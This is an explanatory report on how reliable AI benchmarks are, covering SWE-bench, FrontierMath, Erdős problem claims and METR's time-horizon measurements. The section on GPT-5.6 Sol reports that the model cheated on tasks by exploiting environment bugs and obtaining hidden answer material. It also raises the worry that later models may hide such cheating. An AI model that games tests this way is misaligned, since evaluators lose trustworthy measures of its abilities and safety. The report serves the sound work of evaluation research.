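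The faults were real, though the timing may reflect OpenAI's motives. Datacurve, a company, had already reported a 32% error rate in Pro's grading in May, from a small sample of tasks, according to CodingFleet's *SWE-bench Pro Explained* (2026). Scale AI had a strong incentive to defend its own benchmark, but its staff still discarded 89 tasks. OpenAI's models also don't lead on the repaired version, where GPT-6 Astra scores 96.9%, behind two Anthropic models and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Dan and colleagues tested neither Grok 4.5 nor GPT-5.5, so their results can't show which was better.

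A more serious complaint is that outsiders can't check OpenAI's work. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) points out that OpenAI published its overall findings from both audits but not its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, anyone could recalculate old scores on the sound tasks and see whether the ranking changed. Ganhotra also notes that AI companies now admit in footnotes that models may have memorised some tasks, but keep reporting the scores. Anthropic was still doing so in November 2026, when it reported 93.0% on Pro for Claude Fable 5.2, according to LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro* page.

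### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

Even a fair test checks only what code does, but a software project's maintainers also want it to be readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. *Research Update* (METR, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two of the projects in METR's first trial with programmers. The model passed the hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions and found none that a project could accept unchanged. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, and the reviewers estimated that those four needed another 26 minutes of human work on average. The original programmers had taken 1.3 hours per task, so the model's work had some value, but much less than passing the tests would imply. This may help explain why programmers in the trial were slower with AI.

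METR followed this with a larger study of Verified itself, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 solutions by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and approved only 68%, although the projects had accepted all of them at the time. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, and about half of the solutions that passed the tests were not good enough to accept.

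Some rejections were for poor style, which better instructions might prevent. In others, the code broke something else or didn't fix the bug, so the tests had been too lenient. METR stresses that the models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

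One of METR's results seems to conflict with OpenAI's first audit. The maintainers also reviewed solutions to 27 bugs that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had rejected valid work for only one bug. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as 19%, which is still far below the 59.4% from OpenAI's audit. But OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether particular solutions deserved to pass. METR's sample also included older models, which fail many fair tasks, and none of its tasks came from Django or SymPy. The two results can both be right if many of the solutions that failed unfair tests also had real faults. In that case, repairing the tests in Verified would have raised the scores of 2024 and 2025 models by less than the number of flawed tasks suggests.

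## FrontierMath scores and the Erdős problem claims

Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, have misled people in both directions, even though the answers should be easier to grade than changes to a software project. Each problem has one correct answer, which a program can compare with a key. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, but Epoch measured about 10% for the version released the following April. In June 2026, Epoch announced that it had dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, so later models had probably been better than their scores suggested.

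Early claims that AI had solved open math problems were just as unreliable. In October 2025, OpenAI staff said that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had only found solutions that were already published. Less than three months later, an AI model solved an Erdős problem for which nobody could find an earlier solution.

### How FrontierMath works

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 and later added its hardest problems. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote the 50 original Tier 4 problems as short research projects. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch keeps all but 12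 of the problems private.

A model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer, usually a whole number or a formula. The grader gives one point if the answer matches the key and zero otherwise, so a correct answer scores zero if the key is wrong. The grader doesn't check the reasoning, so a model can get credit for an incomplete argument that happens to reach the right answer. A model can also find a shortcut. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about.

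### Two scores for o3

The 25% that OpenAI reported for o3 on FrontierMath drew attention because no earlier model had passed 2%. Epoch published its own test on 18 April 2025, in which o3 scored 10%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) cites the discrepancy as a reason to scrutinise benchmark claims. Chance can't explain the gap, because the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. They are about 19% to 32% for OpenAI's test of 180 problems and about 7% to 14% for Epoch's test of 290.

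Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have got a higher score because it used better supporting software, gave the model more computing power, or used a different set of problems. The model had also changed. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made the released version cheaper to run and more useful in general. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 on its own benchmark before the release, said every public version used less computing power than the one it had tested.

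The choice of problems probably explains only part of the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If Epoch's 290 problems included those 180, o3 would have scored at least 15.5% with the same 45 answers.

Extra computing power is more likely to be the main cause. OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, according to the news site BusinessGhana. So o3 had probably scored about 10% with less computing power even before OpenAI adapted it for release. The 25% may well have been accurate for a more expensive set-up than the public got, and the error was to read it as the released product's score.

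Epoch's figure also depended on its test settings. In November 2025, Epoch raised the token limit on each attempt tenfold, to a million, because models were increasingly reaching it. Nobody has measured how much the old limit lowered o3's score. GPT-5 had scored 24.83% on Epoch's test by September 2025, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), so a publicly available model almost exactly matched the original claim within nine months.

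### A funder with access to the answers

OpenAI funded FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the company commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch disclosed the funding then but didn't explain OpenAI's access until the following month. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that an AI company was paying for the work, although the contract allowed Epoch to tell them.

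A company that has the answers could train a model on them. It could also use the test to choose between training methods, which would raise the score without the model seeing a solution. In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. OpenAI denied using the problems to guide o3's development. According to The Decoder, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but wrote that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test on held-back problems.

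The economist Paul Romer criticized that plan in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, complaining that Epoch had given a muddled account of the held-back set and that OpenAI would still own and see the 50 problem statements. Access to the statements is weaker than access to the solutions, but a company with enough money could hire mathematicians to solve the problems.

Epoch later compared a newer OpenAI model's scores on problems whose solutions the company had with its scores on the rest.

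| GPT-5.4 Pro | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, the left-hand column should be higher in both rows, but on Tier 4 it is much lower. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. These results are reassuring but far from conclusive, because the ten-point gap on Tiers 1–3 has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. They are also weak evidence about o3, a much earlier model. The held-back set did let outsiders test the suspicion, which they could not do when OpenAI announced the 25%.

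### Errors in 42% of the problems

In January 2026, Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems. Epoch's grader had rejected correct answers to one, and regrading raised the scores of GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2. The other was misstated, so Epoch had to rerun the leading models on it. One of the public problems was also misworded. Several models had solved it as written, but the answer key was for the problem its author had meant to set.

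In May, Epoch AI warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the numbers behind the 42%.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
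| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 reportedly rose from 35% (17 of 48 private problems) to 73% (30 of 41) after the correction, while the order of the models barely changed. Epoch corrected only 12 problems in this tier, so at least one of the 13 additional correct answers must have come from a new attempt at an unchanged problem. Most of the rise could still be due to the corrections.

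A reader in spring 2026 would have concluded from the old score that GPT-5.5 failed about two-thirds of research-level problems with a definite answer, when it failed only about a quarter of the sound ones. The errors could also have made progress seem to stall as models approached 62%, the highest possible score if no model could pass any of the 19 faulty Tier 4 problems.

Readers who used only the models' ranking were misled little, because every model had taken the same flawed test. The ranking is less reliable when two models are close, since each Tier 4 problem was worth about two percentage points and the January regrading raised the scores of only OpenAI's models.

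The ranking is also less reliable when models are tested under different conditions. Epoch counted some failed connections as wrong answers, which affected eight of the 48 problems in the run of xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4 scored 2%, and would have scored 19% in the very unlikely case that it solved all eight. Google's *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system of agents that solved 23 of the 48 problems, a record at the time. Epoch entered the problems itself so that Google's developers never saw them. But the system used its own tools and had no limit on compute, so its lead over ordinary models doesn't show that its underlying model was better.

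Google's old score can't be converted directly to the new scale either. Depending on which problems it had solved, the system could have scored from 39% to 85% on the corrected set, even if its answers to the unaltered problems stayed the same.

### Wrong keys in other benchmarks

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, had a similar fault. In July 2025, the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The organisers made such errors more likely by accepting questions that leading models were marked as getting wrong, since a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the official answer is incorrect.

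Older and easier tests also have errors in their answer keys, though fewer. MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark covering dozens of academic subjects. In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 of its questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer and the answer key listed a different one. The researchers could settle 63 of these cases. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models were right in 61.

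One question is about what happens to US net exports and GDP when an American buys an entertainment system made in China. The answer key lists both as falling. The models all answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds to consumption exactly what it subtracts from net exports.

Correcting those 61 keys would raise every model's score by 1.1 percentage points and leave their order unchanged. The correction is small compared with FrontierMath's, but it matters more near the top of the scale. For a model that scores 95%, wrong keys would account for more than a fifth of its failures.

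Unanimous disagreement among the models is strong evidence that an answer key is wrong, but checking for it catches only some of the errors. An earlier expert review had corrected 85 keys in the same set of questions, and the 12 models had unanimously disagreed with only 34 of the original keys. In the other 51 cases, at least one model agreed with the wrong key or chose another answer. Some models may have learned the wrong answers from copies of MMLU in their training data, which would hide these errors.

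Wrong answer keys also matter more as models improve. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's keys are wrong and no model can match them. A model that solves half of the sound questions scores 45%, and wrong keys account for fewer than one in five of its failures. A model that solves 95% of the sound questions scores 85.5%, and wrong keys account for more than two-thirds of its failures. The faulty tests in SWE-bench followed the same pattern, which is why developers often discover such errors only when the best models have solved nearly all of a benchmark.

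### Ten problems that people had already solved

Unsolved problems have no answer key. Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand scattered through papers and letters, some with cash prizes. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023 and marked each one as open or solved. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems went from open to solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, some of those had old solutions that had only just come to light.

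In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, restated this as "previously unsolved" and said the problems had been open for decades, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers he hadn't seen. Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised (Fortune, 2025).

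GPT-5's search was useful, because finding a forgotten proof in a large literature can save a mathematician months of work. The claim was wrong because it presented a result found in the literature as a new discovery.

The same mistake happened again at Christmas. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left university before finishing, posted an AI proof of Problem 333 and believed it was the first Erdős problem that a model had solved alone. Within hours, another user found that Erdős had solved the problem himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully. By 4 January 2026, he and Price had a solution to Problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and nobody could find an earlier one.

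About 11 weeks after Bloom's correction discredited the evidence for OpenAI's claim, an AI model solved an open Erdős problem, though it was one modest problem rather than ten. The correction showed only that the October posts gave no reason to believe GPT-5 could solve open problems, not that such an ability was far away.

### From one problem to 722 manuscripts

Larger searches followed in 2026. In January, a team led by Google DeepMind examined 700 conjectures marked as open, solved four and found existing solutions to nine more. In May, another DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved nine of 353 open problems, for a few hundred dollars each. Adamczewski and Bloom later counted more strictly in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They grouped the nine results into seven problems and judged that the agent had unambiguously resolved four of them. For one of the others, it had proved only a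 variant, and for another it had settled two of three parts.

The agent wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This establishes that a proof is correct, but people still have to judge whether the proved statement matches Erdős's question. The check also can't show that a result is new, so a correct Lean proof of Problem 333 would not have prevented the embarrassment.

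On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture. This time, OpenAI had privately asked outside mathematicians to check the proof before the announcement, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. One of them, the Fields medallist Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to a leading journal without hesitation. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI published ten more results from its Astra model in August, all with complete Lean proofs.

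Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI ten months earlier, was now convinced. He and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch call the AI solutions to three famous Erdős problems, including unit distance, "a watershed moment". They still object that companies announce successes but say little about failures, cost or human help. To measure these under controlled conditions, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to write their proofs in Lean.

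A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. With so few successes, the 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 10%. The result also depended on which price was used to calculate costs. The researchers didn't yet know Astra's price, so they had budgeted with an older model's, which was about half as high. Astra also disproved a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score because it cost $405 at Astra's true price. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000 across all attempts.

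The 3% is not a general success rate for AI on open problems, because Bloom picked the conjectures for their difficulty and interest, and because a model could find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. But the results include the number of failures as well as successes, unlike OpenAI's earlier announcements.

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026 that reported progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given its internal model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That is about 9%, but it includes partial advances, so the share fully solved was lower. An advisory group of mathematicians had asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, and OpenAI declined. Without access to the model, mathematicians can check a published proof but not how much the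 attempt cost or whether the model would succeed again.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on it. Three out of 722 is only 0.4%, but a day is far too short to check the rest, and one mistake can invalidate every paper that builds on it. The withdrawals don't justify dismissing the other results, which have to be judged on their own proofs.

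Lean removes most of this uncertainty about correctness, because it rejects a proof with a sign error no matter how long the proof is. Kakaes reported in *Transformation* that in September OpenAI had published a Lean-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the six Millennium Prize problems then still open, and that 10,000 AI agents had found the solution.

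## Time horizons and the problem of cheating models

Scores on FrontierMath and SWE-bench aren't directly comparable, and each benchmark eventually saturates. In March 2025, METR proposed a common scale called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR's chart of that rise became some of the best-known evidence that AI was advancing quickly.

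Over the next 20 months, METR changed its tasks, corrected a mistake in its calculations and tested a model that cheated so often that its time horizon was either 11 hours or more than 270, depending on how the cheating was scored. The overall trend still rose steeply after these changes, but the figures for individual models kept changing.

### From success rates to hours

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. They take people anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed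 in one hour and four hours, the length is two hours, the square root of 1 × 4. If METR has no usable times for a task, it relies mostly on expert estimates.

A model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times. METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Plotted against the logarithm of t, p follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from nearly 100% to nearly zero. METR picks the h and β that make the model's results most probable, and gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble others in the set.

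Suppose a model has a 50% horizon, h, of two hours and a β of 1. The curve gives it an 80% chance on a 30-minute task, 67% on a one-hour task, 33% on a four-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. For any success rate p, the horizon is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The even odds of success at that length are an average across tasks, and the odds on a particular task can be very different. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

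METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, although many jobs need that reliability. A researcher who helped design the method wrote for METR that measuring one would take about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, almost all free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% on tasks of any length, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

### New tasks and a fitting mistake

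In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or models could easily cheat. METR re-estimated 14 models, including these:

| Model | Horizon on the old tasks | Horizon on the new tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
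| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, so progress looked faster. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, making growth about a quarter faster, although METR calculated both figures from mostly the same models. METR thinks the new tasks had a slightly different spread of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models.

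The new set had 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had measured human times for only five of them, down from six in the old set, and estimated the other 26. The best models' horizons were about to enter this range, where METR knew least about how long the tasks took.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its software had applied a penalty that grew with the square of β. Statisticians often use such penalties to avoid fitting random noise, but this one had no good justification and made every curve a little too shallow. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the mistake had inflated the strongest models' horizons. Removing the penalty lowered recent estimates by up to 20%, while many earlier models' horizons changed less.

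### Claude Opus 4.6 at the edge of the test

The mistake prompted a METR researcher to check how much the results depended on other choices. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest horizon at the time, just under 12 hours, and was the most sensitive to them. Its confidence interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The analysis published by METR supports all of the following estimates:

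| Method | Opus 4.6's horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method, all tasks | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Same slope (β) for every model | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correction for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Nearly all of the drop on private tasks came from excluding a few public tasks in AI research, where Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor, including one where success rose from zero to 100%. These tasks involve improving a program's performance step by step. Opus 4.6 was most likely just unusually good at this kind of work, which happened to be common among METR's longest tasks, and it also did well on other tasks of this type. The drop could also suggest contamination, since about 15% of the tasks were public, but Anthropic told METR that it had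 not trained on those tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10% without the public tasks.

The noise correction addresses a different problem, which is error in the task lengths. METR's researcher estimated that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably there partly because someone overestimated them, so a model that solves a "20-hour" task may have done only ten hours' work. To correct for this, the researcher added more noise to the data, measured how far the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The result suggests that METR's standard figure for Opus 4.6 should come down by 25% to 40%, but the researcher could not rule out no reduction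 at all or a reduction of 60%.

Opus 4.6 occasionally made careless mistakes on tasks that take people only a few minutes, and the standard method gave it a longer 50% horizon as a result. When the researcher changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Failure on an easy task is almost impossible under a steep curve, so even a few failures force the fit towards a shallower curve, which crosses 80% earlier and 50% later. Using one slope for all models reduces this problem, and it also gave the best predictions for tasks left out of the fit.

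The slope matters so much because Opus 4.6 was near the upper end of METR's task range, which had no tasks longer than 30 hours. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of 16-hour tasks, and there is little data on anything longer. Its horizon is 24 hours if β is 1, 31 hours if β is 0.6 (close to the slope for Opus 4.6), and 62 hours if β is 0.3. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

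These uncertainties look less serious when converted into calendar time. The highest figure for Opus 4.6 in the table is 2.25 times the lowest. At one doubling every 131 days, time horizons would grow by that factor in about five months.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR ran the same tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In some attempts it obtained information METR had hidden, including material about the expected answer. Sol found its exploits while working on individual tasks, whereas Sakana's came out of a long search.

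| Scoring of attempts with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not published |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the attempts with cheating left no data for several of the long tasks, and long tasks determine a strong model's horizon.

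The same results can produce such different figures. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks, solving 20 honestly, failing 30 and cheating on 50. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the testers leave out the cheating attempts (20 of 50), and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its horizon is shorter than these tasks under the first two rules but longer under the third, possibly beyond the longest task in the set.

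METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for someone who wants the work done, because a model that steals the answer hasn't fixed the program. But this rule may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. Leaving out the attempts where the model cheated assumes that it would have done about as well on those tasks as on similar ones where it didn't cheat, which is doubtful if models tend to cheat when they are stuck. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding exploits also takes skill, and that skill matters for safety.

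Even the minimum of 11.3 hours could be too high. METR looks for cheating with keyword searches, other language models and human reviewers, and any cheating these checks miss counts as honest success. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so a different prompt might have produced a different horizon for the same model.

METR endorsed none of the three figures. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. It therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or had reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

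This judgement was reasonable, but it was weaker evidence than a measurement. The trend shows what to expect from a typical new model, so it is least useful for spotting a model that has jumped ahead of it, which is the case most important for a safety evaluation to catch. The benchmark scores could have revealed a jump, but they came from OpenAI, the company under evaluation, which also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says it did not change its conclusions because of OpenAI's review, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

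METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report this much cheating and concealment, it would probably also notice something more dangerous. A later model that appeared to cheat much less might worry METR more, because it might only have learned to hide its cheating.

METR used other evidence in its next evaluations of Anthropic's models. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026) then judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because of the model's result in that contest and information from Anthropic. Such tests can still show that one model is stronger than another, but they don't measure either model's time horizon in hours.

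### Doubts about the human times

Critics have also questioned METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin mainly objects that METR found most of its testers through its staff's professional contacts, had only about three successful times per task, and paid people by the hour, with a speed bonus only for the fastest. Witkin also points to METR's original paper, which reports that the maintainers of METR's own software were 5 to 18 times faster than the hired testers on real issues in that software.

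METR largely agrees about the levels. It says its times probably overstate how long experts need, and that a horizon is closer to what a new employee or freelancer unfamiliar with the project could do. An employer comparing AI with experienced staff should therefore expect a much shorter horizon. This fits METR's first trial with programmers, in which AI slowed people down most on the tasks they knew best.

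The dispute over the trend is harder to resolve. If every task took a fifth of the time METR assigned to it, every horizon would be five times too long, but the doubling time would be the same. Models would reach any given horizon 2.3 doublings later, or about ten months at 131 days per doubling. If the assigned times were 18 times too long, the delay would be about 18 months.

Witkin replies that the errors are probably not uniform. Expertise may save little time on a two-minute task and a great deal on a ten-hour one. If METR's times were right for short tasks but four times too long for long ones, Opus 4.5's horizon would be 80 minutes instead of 320, and the rise since the first GPT-4 would be 23-fold instead of 91-fold. Each doubling would have taken about 44% longer. Models would still have improved very quickly, but a forecast based on METR's doubling time would overestimate the pace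 of progress.

A METR researcher has argued that errors of this kind can't change the long-run trend much, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. The argument is stronger for the rise since 2019 than for a single year. The researcher also passes on a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that systematic errors in the estimates for long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

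ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons, treating the time humans take on each task as uncertain rather than exact. Witkin had pointed out that METR's intervals ignored this uncertainty, and expected it to be enormous. Including it widened the intervals by only 14%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation.

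That reanalysis also found a bias in the opposite direction from the ones Witkin describes. METR ignores failed human attempts, although someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task takes them longer than six hours. Counting those attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time, and has asked METR for the data.

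Human time may also be a poor guide to how difficult tasks are for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allowed the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI to be curved rather than assuming a straight line. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty barely increased between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rise between GPT-4, at under four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour, required less improvement than it seemed to. This can't explain the later rise from one hour to many, because difficulty increases almost steadily with the logarithm of human time in that range.

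Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work, so a claim about how long a task AI can do needs to specify the kind of task. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but horizons for using a computer through its graphical interface were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. At those ratios, a model with a one-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only 36 to 90 seconds in a graphical interface.

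### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published results on a new set of harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon in March 2025 was about one hour, so it doubled roughly every four months over the next 20 months, close to METR's figure.

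The rise is too large for any of the known errors to explain. Time horizons grew about 460-fold in under four years, from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 27 hours. If the longest tasks were really 18 times shorter, which is the largest gap between METR's testers and the maintainers of its software, and the short tasks needed no correction, horizons would still have grown about 25-fold. Epoch AI also found that progress had sped up on three measures of AI ability, but one of them was METR's time horizon, and all three were concentrated in programming and mathematics.

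The speed of the rise is less certain than the rise itself. METR's doubling times have ranged from 196 days for the period since 2019 to 89 days for the period since 2024, and they changed when largely the same models were tested on different tasks. Exact horizons are the least certain. Saying that one model reaches 12 hours and another 10 means little, because a reasonable change of method can move either figure by several hours.

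The 27-hour figure also applies only to work that a program can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. One estimate for the best models of 1 September was 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's own figure for real research work, making that figure about 12 minutes. The 26.7 hours comes from converting scores on Epoch's general index of AI ability into time horizons, not from a METR measurement, so the conversion may explain some of the gap. Some real assignments may also be impossible to complete as given. If more than a fifth were, no model could reach 80% success at any task length.

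Still, METR's own cautions give reason to expect a large gap between test tasks and real work, and Hong found a similar gap when no model met Epoch's standard for its employees. Companies can train models extensively on tasks with automatic scoring because they can use the scores to decide which attempts to reward. They have no such signal for choosing a good research question.

METR therefore included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In another, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly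 below it. These ratings can show that models improved, but unlike a time horizon they don't give a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

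## Tests of hacking ability, from CyberSecEval 2 to Claude Mythos

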